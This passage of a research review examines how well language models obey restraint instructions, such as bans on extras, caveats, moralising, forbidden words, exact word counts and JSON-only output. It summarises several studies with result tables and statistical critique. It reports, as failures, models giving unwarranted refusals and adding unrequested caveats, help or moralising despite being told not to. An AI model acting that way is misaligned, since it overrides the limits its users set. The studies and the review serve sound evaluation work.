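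Models could also acquire these habits without being penalised for omissions. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn accidental associations because developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. For instance, GPT-5.1 responded to a plain-English list of activities for different kinds of weather by writing Python code, apparently because the list repeated the word "if". Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to patterns in that data.

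They also checked whether rewording the prompts would remove the failures. In each of nine experiments, they took 45 prompts that had produced an inappropriate response, made 20 altered versions of each and sampled 100 replies to every version. The failure rates fell only marginally, which is some evidence that small changes in phrasing don't easily overcome a trained habit. But the failures were things like needless code and unwarranted refusals, and the prompts came from a search for failures, so the result may not extend to ordinary requests with a stated limit.

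### An experiment that trained the habit in

Commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of training. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, therefore made three variants of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same tasks and the same fine-tuning procedure. The variants learned from different example replies:

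- The baseline learned from replies that answered the question directly and proportionately.
- The over-answering variant learned from replies that avoided giving too little, by adding context or related help where a short answer seemed insufficient.
- The minimal variant learned from replies that gave only the minimum sufficient answer.

The training set was small and repetitive, with 240 tasks that Han built from 12 original cases.

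Han then tested all three variants on 50 new Chinese items with three different instructions to limit the answer. One asked for an informative answer without rambling or unrelated additions, another asked the model to cover only the current request, and the last asked it not to add unrequested help. The table gives the average reply length in Chinese characters.

| | Informative, no rambling | Only the current request | No unrequested help |
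|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.44 | 22.16 | 24.10 |
| Over-answering | 33.78 | 40.38 | 28.64 |
| Minimal | 28.74 | 27.28 | 26.96 |
| Over-answering minus baseline | +10.34 | +18.22 | +4.54 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.78 to 19.84 | 7.96 to 31.68 | −0.48 to 9.78 |

The over-answering variant wrote more than the baseline under every request, although the last interval includes zero, so that difference could be chance. Han reasons that if the variant had only learned to write longer replies by default, the requests should have brought the two models closer together. The main comparison doesn't quite establish whether they did, because it gives no lengths for the same items without a restraint request, so it doesn't show how much the requests changed the length of each model's replies.

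Length is only a rough measure of restraint, since 18 extra characters could be a caveat or just a wordier answer. The minimal variant, which learned from minimal examples, gave longer replies than the baseline under all three requests.

Further checks support the direction of the main result. The training context had differed between the variants, so Han retrained them with a common system prompt to check whether this had caused the gap. The gap persisted, averaging 43.55 characters over the three requests. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 33.05 characters for the baseline, 81.67 for the over-answering variant and 27.34 for the minimal one. The gap between the first two was 48.62 characters (95% interval 44.25 to 52.99). In the original experiment the gap had averaged only 11 characters, so its size depends heavily on the set-up.

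More training could also strengthen or reverse the habit. Han trained the baseline on over-answering examples in a later stage, and its replies to "only the current request" grew from about 22 to 97 characters. Training the over-answering variant to prefer minimal replies cut its average reply from about 40 characters to 13. These later tests used only 12 items per request.

### Planning too much and failing to stop

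A model can exceed a limit by selecting too much content for its answer, or by continuing after it has given a sufficient one. Han tested the second possibility by starting the model's reply with a sufficient answer and letting the model continue. For the leap-year question, the reply would already contain "366", and the test would measure whether the model stopped there.

The over-answering variant stopped immediately in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the baseline and 63 for the minimal variant. Its continuations were on average only 1.54 characters longer than the baseline's, with an interval from −0.01 to 3.66. The gap was 3.22 characters when the prompt asked the model to cover only the current request, and there was almost no gap with a neutral prompt. The difference was much clearer in the 7B versions, where the over-answering variant stopped immediately in 3 of 100 cases and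 the baseline in 49. Continuations there averaged 52.90 characters for the over-answering variant and 11.40 for the baseline.

An annotation of 80 replies from the Qwen models separated the two kinds of failure. In 10% the model had planned too much, in 23.75% it had failed to stop, and in another 10% it had done both. The mix depended on the request:

| Request | Planned too much | Failed to stop |
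|---|---|---|
| Only the current request | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| No unrequested help | 2.5% | 35.0% |

Each request got 40 replies, so each of these percentages represents between 1 and 14 replies. If the pattern is real, changing the request for restraint can change which extras appear as well as how many. For example, a model told to stick to the question might still include too much background, while one told not to offer help might answer briefly and then add a suggestion anyway.

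Han also considered whether models write more because they are unsure. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between verbosity and uncertainty. But when Han examined 24 replies from the over-answering variant, the model was more confident in its word choices in the longer replies. The sample is too small to settle the question in general.

### What Han's experiment leaves open

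The most important caveat is that the over-answering variant's example replies were usually longer than the baseline's, and this difference was bigger than the one between the baseline's examples and the minimal variant's. The over-answering variant may therefore have learned only to write longer replies, not to resist limits in particular. Han points out that the variant kept going in the forced-continuation test even when it could have stopped early, but acknowledges that the study can't estimate the causal effect with length held constant.

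The proposed cause is that post-training penalizes omissions more than additions, but the main experiment used no penalties. Its models learned to imitate replies written to avoid omissions. The result makes it more plausible that a trained tendency to say more can persist despite a request to say less, but it doesn't show that unequal penalties cause that tendency in commercial assistants.

### Differences between restraint requests

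Two smaller probes in Han's study are more directly relevant to wording. Each tested the variants with several restraint requests, and the table gives the average reply length in Chinese characters.

| Request | Baseline, first probe | Over-answering, first probe | Baseline, second probe | Over-answering, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer minimally | 26.00 | 87.17 | 33.17 | 55.50 |
| Put the answer first | 25.83 | 76.67 | 24.50 | 56.67 |
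| No extra help | 25.83 | 49.83 | 24.00 | 58.67 |
| No extra caution | not tested | not tested | 24.00 | 65.17 |

The first probe suggests that the effect of wording depends on training. The baseline wrote about 26 characters whatever the request, while the over-answering variant's average ranged from 50 to 87 characters depending on how the prompt asked for restraint. In the second probe, though, the variant's averages under the same three kinds of request were within about 3 characters of each other, and the order of the requests by length was reversed.

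Chance could account for much of this. Han does not state how many replies each average covers, but all 42 averages reported for the two probes, including those for the minimal variant and for opposite requests, are multiples of one-sixth. That suggests about six replies per average, few enough for one long reply to move an average by 10 characters or more.

The requests also aren't equivalent, since "put the answer first" allows any amount of advice afterwards and "no extra help" allows a long explanation.

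For each restraint request, Han also tried a closely related request to expand the reply or add something. In five of the seven pairs, the over-answering variant wrote more when asked to hold back than when asked to expand. A model this small may hardly have been responding to the requests at all, in which case we can learn little about how wording suppresses a habit by comparing them.

Han's English replication, which used variants of SmolLM2-1.7B, found a different result. The requests did affect length, with the baseline averaging 229 characters under "informative, no rambling" and 138 under "only the current request". But the over-answering variant's replies were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount under all three requests (83, 88 and 91 characters), so its stronger habit didn't make it more sensitive to the choice of request.

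The comparison closest to "answer only this" is exploratory and used SmolLM2 without Han's additional training. The model's replies averaged 122 characters with an instruction to give only the answer and 354 with an instruction to give no extra help. These instructions aren't equivalent, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone either.

### Six commercial and open models

Han also tested six existing models with three kinds of true restraint instruction: no extra caveats, no suggested next steps, and no moralising. The annotations record whether each reply obeyed, partly obeyed or disobeyed, and the table shows how many fully obeyed.

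| Model | No extra caveats | No next steps | No moralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 12 | 14 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 12 | 13 of 16 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen | 7 of 12 | 13 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 12 | 7 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 2 of 7 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 4 of 12 | 4 of 16 | 0 of 8 |

Altogether, the models fully obeyed 58% of the time on caveats, 64% on next steps and 40% on moralising. Most failures on the last two were partial, but 18 of the 30 failures on caveats were outright disobedience. Han concludes that problems with restraint cluster around a tendency to be "too much assistant", and that models are not simply bad at following instructions. The results are compatible with that, but the samples are small, and many differences between models could be due to chance. Han also didn't compare equivalent wordings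 of the same restriction, so the results can't show how much of the disobedience better wording would have prevented.

### Forbidden words

The preprint *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gives a more precise account of suppression for one narrow kind of instruction, the ban on a particular word. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had a natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". Each prompt asked for exactly one English word and forbade the natural answer ("Do not use the word 'Paris'"). Rana drew 16 replies to each prompt, 40,000 in all. Rana reran every experiment for the current version of the preprint, which corrects several errors in the first.

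Let *P*₀ be the probability that the model begins its answer with the word when the prompt doesn't forbid it. Rana fitted the chance of a violation as

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At *P*₀ = 0 this gives σ(−2.95), or about 5%. At *P*₀ = 1 it gives σ(−0.19), or about 45%. So by this formula, the instruction still works slightly more often than not when the model would otherwise be certain to say the word. The observed rates rise in much the same way:

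| *P*₀ | Prompts | Replies containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The formula predicts these averages well but individual prompts poorly. Two prompts with the same *P*₀ can have very different violation rates.

Rana also compared the word's probability with and without the ban, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. In 40% of the 624 failures, the ban had reduced the probability noticeably but not enough, and in another 33% it had made little difference. In the remaining 27%, compared with only 13% of successes, the ban had raised the probability, presumably because naming a word can also prime the model to use it. The increase was especially large for words with a *P*₀ below 0.2,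 averaging 0.41 across the 62 failures in that group.

To find out where the suppression happens, Rana copied internal values from a run without the ban into a run with it. The model processes text through 28 layers in sequence, and copying values from the early ones changed nothing. In prompts where the ban had worked, copying values at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which undid much of the suppression. In prompts where the ban had failed, copying values from the late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15. The ban therefore seems to affect the answer through the last few layers, whether it lowers or raises the word's probability. Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" doesn't explain the failures, since it occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

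### What carries over to "no extras"

The more often a model adds caveats when the prompt doesn't mention them, the more often it will probably add them when told not to. An evaluator could test this by counting how many replies contain a caveat when there is no restriction, then checking whether that rate predicts violations.

The numbers themselves do not carry over, because they come from one model and one-word answers, and Rana's task creates an unusual conflict in which the forbidden word is the correct answer. An instruction to leave out extras might be easier to follow because it creates no such conflict. For example, "366" answers the leap-year question completely.

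It might be harder in another respect, because Rana's ban covers one word at one position, while an extra can take many forms and appear anywhere in the reply. If a model had independent 5% chances of adding something before the answer, in it and after it, about 14% of its replies would break the instruction.

The finding about naming is even less certain to transfer, because "Do not add caveats" names a category rather than a specific word, and "no extras" names neither. Rana suggests that wordings that avoid naming the forbidden word might work better, but does not test them.

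The formula also suggests that the wording of a ban matters much more where the habit it forbids is strong, though neither study tested this. Suppose a less effective wording with the same meaning changed the −2.95 to −2.45 and left everything else alone. At *P*₀ = 0 the violation rate would rise from about 5% to 8%, a difference of 3 percentage points. At *P*₀ = 1 it would rise from about 45% to 58%, a difference of 12 points. If restraint instructions behave similarly, an evaluator who tests only requests that rarely lead to extras could miss most of the effect of wording.

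## Rewording the restriction and the request around it

The most detailed evidence on equivalent wordings comes from tests of exact word counts. An instruction such as "Answer using exactly eight words" resembles a restraint instruction because it forbids a ninth word, but it also forbids a seven-word reply, which contains no extras. Zhan and colleagues wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, and gave each a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They sent every request to thirteen models from seven providers, without a system prompt, and collected three replies under each wording of the limit.

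The main results exclude two Gemini models because their saved replies were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the software recorded them. Each rate in this table covers 3,300 replies from the remaining eleven models.

| Wording (N is the target) | Compliance rate | Difference from the first wording, in points (95% interval) | Average miss, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
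| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | | 0.71 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | −10.4 (−17.1 to −4.4) | 1.00 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | −8.6 (−14.6 to −2.6) | 0.91 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | −20.5 (−29.0 to −12.9) | 2.96 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | −2.6 (−6.3 to 3.2) | 0.83 |
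| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | +0.7 (−2.2 to 4.5) | 0.67 |

The 21-percentage-point gap between wordings is unlikely to be due to chance. The drops for "Do not use", "Never use" and "Avoid using" all remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhan and colleagues also reran the first wording in a later experiment, where it scored 49.2%, almost the same as before.

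Even the best wording failed half the time, so difficulty with counting causes many of the failures. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote the six-word sentence "The capital of France is Paris" when the target was five words.

### Negation is only part of the explanation

The obvious guess is that models handle negative instructions badly. But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" contains a double negative and did as well as the plain positive sentence. Zhan and colleagues also tested two more positive wordings, on the nine models whose settings they could match to the original run:

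| Wording | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Making the positive sentence longer lowered the score by 6.7 points, and putting the number at the end lowered it by 18.2. Neither version contained a negative word. The avoidance wording scored only 2.9 points below the positive sentence that ends with the number. Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, the position of the number, negation and sentence structure all contribute, but that their wordings change too many of these at once to separate their effects.

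They then tried four more ways of telling a model to avoid or exclude other lengths. The next table splits the failures by direction.

| Wording | Exact | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words." | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
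| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N." | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

The kind of misunderstanding a person might have doesn't explain these differences. The five annotators who checked for equivalence judged these six wordings at all four targets. They all agreed that the positive sentence and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet models obeyed the second 12.2 points less often. The other four wordings were each read that way in 90% or 95% of judgements. The annotators did not rate the remaining wordings in the first table, though "Do not use more or fewer than N words" is hard to read any other way.

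These results show a pattern that Zhan and colleagues do not discuss. The four of their twelve wordings that contain the unbroken phrase "exactly N words" scored between 46.9% and 54.9%, while the other eight scored between 18.7% and 40.8%. Perhaps models respond more to a stock phrase that is common in their training data than to the sentence around it. That would explain why two wordings that begin with "Avoid" differ by 18 points, and why a double negative did no harm.

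This pattern was spotted after the fact in a dozen sentences, and at least one model doesn't fit it. In the nine-model test, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 83.0% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N" and only 35.7% of the time with the positive sentence that ends with the number. Putting "exactly N words" into the worst wordings would directly test whether compliance recovers.

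### How many of these failures are extras

"Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both produced fewer overlong replies than the positive sentence did (about 14% against 19%). They scored worse overall because they made models write too little. But only an overlong reply can contain an extra, so these two would have been the better instructions if the aim had been to stop models from saying too much.

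Stock openings such as "Here is" or "The answer is" were also rare, appearing in fewer than 0.4% of replies under every wording. A more typical overlong reply was Claude Haiku 4.5's "Jupiter is the largest planet here", which adds an unnecessary sixth word to a complete five-word sentence. With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of replies were only one or two words long, compared with 0.5% with the positive sentence. When the target was five words, GPT-5.5 answered a question about gold's chemical symbol with "Au", which a user who wanted a short answer would probably have liked.

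Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other limits, using a positive, a negative and an avoidance wording of each. These are the pooled results for the six models that took part in both, again without Gemini:

| Limit | Positive | Negative | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |

Wording had a large effect on the keyword results, but the effect had little to do with extras. Replies could fail by omitting the keyword or by repeating it, and nearly all the additional failures were omissions. With a Gemini model included, the share of replies without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under the avoidance wording, while the share that repeated it fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. Some models may have read "avoid" near the keyword as a ban on the keyword itself.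 GPT-4o mini's compliance rate fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0% to 91.0%.

The 8-to-12-word limit is more like the limits people set in practice, since it allows a range of lengths. With this limit, the negative wording made no clear difference (the interval for its 3.6-point drop includes zero), but the avoidance wording lowered compliance by 8.8 points. The effect varied a lot by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 98.7% and 100%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.7% with the positive wording to 49.3% with the avoidance wording.

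### Rewording can change which model looks best

When Zhan and colleagues ranked the eleven models under "Use no word count except N" instead of the positive sentence, 24.1% of the pairs that could be compared switched order. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place (80.7%) to fifth (24.0%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place with 41.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

Some pairs of models swap places in the ranking even when the wording stays the same. The rates in the paper's tables show that 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) did so between two runs of the positive sentence. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed 7.4% of pairs, no more than repeating the positive sentence did. The 24.1% reversal rate is well above the 9.1% from repetition, and its 95% interval runs from 17.0% to 36.4%.

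The results for Claude Opus 4.8 also show how much depends on which wordings an evaluator tries. Its compliance rate stayed between 78.3% and 82.3% across the six wordings in the first table, the steadiest of the eleven models, and an evaluator who tested only those wordings would have called it robust. Zhan and colleagues warn against using their worst-wording scores as a general ranking of models, since the worst score depends on the list of wordings.

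### "JSON and nothing else"

A smaller test with JSON is the part of the study closest to "no extras". Six models had to reply with a JSON object with exactly the requested fields, and the checker failed any reply with text outside the object. The paper identifies the three wordings only as positive, negative and avoidance, so readers can't judge from it how closely the three match in meaning.

| Model | Positive | Negative | Avoidance |
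|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 70.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0% | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

In the pooled figures, avoidance wording did best and positive wording worst, the reverse of the counting result. This reversal comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini. Without it, the averages are 14.3%, 13.6% and 13.7%, which is essentially no effect, and DeepSeek Chat did somewhat better with the positive wording. Zhan and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of limit, but the test shows only that rewording a "nothing else" instruction can change one model's compliance by 48 points.

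Nearly every failure was a reply that a JSON parser couldn't read, and almost none had the wrong fields. The paper does not report separately how many of these replies had added sentences, broke off early or had code fences, which are lines of three backticks that a chat window turns into a shaded box. The two failures it prints in full both have code fences around a correct object. When asked who wrote *Hamlet*, GPT-4o mini used a code fence under the positive wording but not under the avoidance wording. Replies that broke off early are probably not the main cause, because the printed objects contain only an answer and a sentence of explanation, which would fit easily within the 120 tokens that Zhan and colleagues allowed in the counting experiments.

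If code fences account for most of the failures, the test measured a narrow formatting habit. A program that expects bare JSON will fail on a fence just as it would on "Sure, here it is", so for that purpose a fence is an extra, but a person reading the reply in a chat window would barely notice it. If the checker removed formatting marks and kept every word, most of the Claude models' replies might pass, and the 48-point gap for GPT-4o mini might nearly disappear.

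Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, tested a similar instruction with far more replies and weaker models. They presented the work at a workshop in April 2026. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object with the category, a supporting quotation and three telling phrases from the text. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases of it, and ran each of them three times. The four prompts put the restraint instruction differently:

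- The base prompt has "Output only the JSON object" and a ban on explanations or text outside it.
- Paraphrase 1 has "Output only JSON" and "Do not include any text before or after the JSON."
- Paraphrase 2 has "No commentary or formatting is allowed outside the JSON object."
- Paraphrase 3 has "The output is only JSON" and "No additional keys or text are allowed."

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of replies that were only JSON, and the figure in brackets is the share that contained valid JSON, with or without other text.

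| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.0% (94.7%) | 2.4% (14.8%) | 5.8% (27.8%) | 13.2% (96.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.6% (98.6%) | 4.1% (31.2%) | 13.5% (97.9%) | 0.0% (30.9%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.8% (38.2%) | 3.3% (28.9%) | 12.6% (88.6%) | 1.3% (14.1%) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 12.9% (97.3%) | 13.0% (98.1%) | 13.0% (97.9%) | 11.1% (84.7%) |
| LFM2 8B | 13.1% (97.4%) | 13.4% (98.0%) | 13.2% (98.0%) | 13.0% (96.1%) |
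| Mistral 7B | 15.2% (97.1%) | 15.1% (96.0%) | 15.4% (97.5%) | 15.2% (96.8%) |
| Hermes 3 8B | 13.8% (98.4%) | 13.9% (98.8%) | 14.0% (99.2%) | 13.9% (98.5%) |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.0% (96.8%) | 0.0% (95.1%) | 0.0% (98.1%) | 0.0% (97.7%) |

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 have wording gaps of 11 to 14 points, and the other five models have gaps of less than 2 points. Randomness can't account for the larger drops in Qwen2.5, because it produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the news items when Maiti and Chowdhury repeated the base prompt. The paraphrases hardly affected Qwen2.5's choice of category, which matched its choice under the base prompt about 95% of the time.

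Most of the drop in compliance, however, comes from broken JSON rather than added text. Among Llama 3's replies that contained valid JSON, about 15% had nothing else under the base prompt, compared with about 16% under paraphrase 1. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 14% and 13%. The paraphrase made both models worse at writing JSON but barely changed how often they added text to it. The clear exception is Qwen2.5 under paraphrase 3, where the share of replies containing only valid JSON fell to zero.

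The prompts also aren't fully equivalent. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 require the three phrases to be "a list", but the other two prompts leave that word out. Qwen2.5 broke down on exactly the two prompts without it. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON needs around a list. Those prompts arguably left out information the model needed. This doesn't explain Llama 3, which did badly on paraphrase 2 as well.

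The absolute rates are somewhat suspect. Six models from different developers all scored between 12.9% and 15.2% under the base prompt, which would be a strange coincidence if each had its own tendency to add text. Something in the shared set-up, such as how the software ended or recorded replies, may have limited the scores. Maiti and Chowdhury don't discuss this. Their main measure of success checks the contents of the JSON object, and a reply can pass even if there is text around it. Llama 3 passed that measure 51.0% of the time under the base prompt, although only 14.0% of its replies obeyed the instruction to output only JSON.

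### Rewording the rest of the prompt

An evaluator can also reword both the restriction and the request around it while keeping the restriction's meaning fixed. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with the 541 prompts of IFEval, the benchmark discussed earlier. They created IFEval++ by giving each prompt nine variants, which they called "cousins". The paper appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

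The cousins come in three kinds, with three of each per prompt. Take an original that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well:

- A rephrasing asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject, with the same minimum.
- A distractor prompt keeps the original text and adds a compatible requirement, such as plain paragraphs with a blank line between them.
- A reconfigured prompt changes the limit itself, for example to "around 450 words", or changes the task.

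Only the rephrasings are meant to be equivalent to the original. One language model wrote all the cousins, and a second, GPT-5-mini, which was given the checker's code, screened them. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, GPT-5-mini caught all but three. Dong and colleagues say they also put substantial work into checking the prompts by hand, but they did not document that work.

They tested 46 models and used the strict score throughout. Their main measure, reliable@10, is the share of items on which a model complies with the original and all nine cousins. For four of the models, the table shows reliable@10 and the share of items on which the model complied with the original and all three cousins of a given kind.

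| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigured prompts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 61.8%. That is the relative drop for Qwen3 0.6B across all three kinds of cousin, equivalent to 35.8 percentage points. With rephrasings alone, the drop is 16.6 points for Qwen3 0.6B, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 3.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

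Even those smaller falls overstate the effect of wording, because a model is less likely to pass four tests than one even if the wording stays the same. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same original prompt ten times at temperature 1. Llama 3.3 70B complied on 92.1% of items in a single attempt, but complied all ten times on only 85.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 73.0% to 53.0%. Chance alone can therefore cause a substantial drop. With ten different prompts, the two models complied all ten times on 71.0% and 34.8% of items. Subtracting one drop from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of rephrasing, because the models answered the ten different prompts without random sampling. That would require comparing four rephrasings with four repeats of one prompt at the same temperature.

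Most of IFEval's instructions have nothing to do with restraint, but Dong and colleagues break down the results by instruction type for six strong models. When all ten prompts must succeed, average compliance with the instruction to end on a set phrase and add nothing after it falls from 93.3% to 74.4%. Compliance falls from 93.6% to 74.2% for repeating the request before saying anything else and from 92.5% to 56.8% for replying in JSON, but only from 99.1% to 96.0% for including a title in a particular format. The restraint-like instructions therefore seem more fragile than simple formatting. However, the JSON percentages are all consistent with just 17 items, and the reconfigured JSON prompts changed the task so that it imposed the format indirectly. Some of the JSON failures may therefore come from models missing an implied requirement.

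Dong and colleagues also tested ways to predict which prompts a model would obey. One was how predictable the prompt's text was to the model, a rough measure of how familiar the wording is. If familiar phrases such as "exactly N words" were easier to obey, predictability should have helped identify the obeyed prompts. They scored each predictor by how often it would rank an obeyed prompt above a disobeyed one, so chance is 0.5. Predictability scored 0.50 for Qwen3 8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B, and the models' stated confidence did about as poorly. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values scored 0.76 for both. This counts somewhat against familiarity as an explanation, but the prompts also differed in their tasks and limits, which could have hidden an effect of familiar wording.

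Adding a line to the system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions well did not improve reliable@10 over the default set-up, and some invented personas lowered it by up to 8.2%. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on similar sets of cousin prompts, its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%.

### When only the opening line changes

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, kept the instruction limiting the answer fixed and reworded the line before the task. Their preprint covers five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Every multiple-choice prompt contained "Return only one letter: A, B, C, or D." They used three opening lines that requested the correct answer and three that requested an incorrect one, such as "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question." In a sentiment task, they requested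 either the true label or its opposite.

The researchers did not score whether the wording of a request affects compliance with a nearby restriction, although the design looks ideal for testing this. They read the model's probabilities for the four letters and took the highest as its answer, so the model had no opportunity to add anything. In a third task, with arithmetic problems, the models wrote full replies to prompts that included "do not explain", but the scoring program extracted the final number and ignored any explanation.

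The study measures how often a model gave its usual answer when the opening line asked for something else. The table gives this failure rate for two of the datasets, counting only questions that the model got right when asked normally. Each cell shows the average and standard deviation across the three wordings.

| Model size | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Sentiment of financial news |
|---|---|---|
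| 0.8B | 79.8% ± 13.9 | 97.7% ± 2.6 |
| 2B | 92.1% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 3.4 |
| 4B | 36.1% ± 28.2 | 32.5% ± 27.4 |
| 9B | 20.1% ± 15.2 | 57.3% ± 47.5 |
| 27B | 0.5% ± 0.4 | 2.4% ± 1.3 |

A standard deviation of 47.5 across three wordings means that the best and worst of them differed by at least 82 points, even though all three asked for the same thing, the opposite label. When the opening line asked for the true answer instead, rewording it had little effect on accuracy, which had a standard deviation of no more than 1.3 points on these two datasets at any size.

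The wording thus made a big difference only when the instruction went against what the model would normally do, and then mainly in mid-sized models. The smallest models nearly always ignored the instruction and the largest nearly always obeyed it, which left little room for wording to matter. Telling a model to leave out extras also goes against its habits, so wording may matter in the same way there. If so, a study comparing wordings of that restriction would find the largest differences in models that obey it some of the time, and might find none in a model that always or never obeys. The evidence for this is indirect, since asking for a wrong answer is a much odder request than asking for a short one.

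### Positive and negative ways of stating a limit

A common piece of advice about prompts is to tell the model what to do, and not what to avoid. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models coped better with negated text after someone had paraphrased it in positive terms. Their own pooled results for counts, keywords and ranges point the same way, with the plain positive sentence at or very near the top each time. The results for individual models are less tidy. These are the compliance rates for exact word counts, from the first experiment:

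| Model | "Answer using exactly" | "Do not use more or fewer" | "Never use more or fewer" | "Avoid using any number … other than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 67.0% | 64.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | 29.7% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
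| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 38.3% | 38.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3% | 28.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3% | 17.3% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.3% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |

The three highest-scoring models lost little or nothing under plain prohibitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 even did 8.7 points better with "Never use more or fewer", though with 300 replies per cell, three to each request, that difference could be partly luck. Seven of the other eight models lost between 5 and 25 points under both prohibitions. The advice to word instructions positively may therefore matter less as models improve, but eleven models are too few to be sure. Even GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost about 20 points with the roundabout "Avoid using" sentence.

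The advice to use positive wording has weaker support when the aim is restraint. In the JSON test, positive wording was the best for DeepSeek Chat but by far the worst for GPT-4o mini. Maiti and Chowdhury's prompts combine positive and negative statements, so they can't show which works better. Rana found that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, which is a theoretical reason to prefer positive wording. But nobody in these studies tested whether naming caveats or follow-up offers makes a model more likely to include them.

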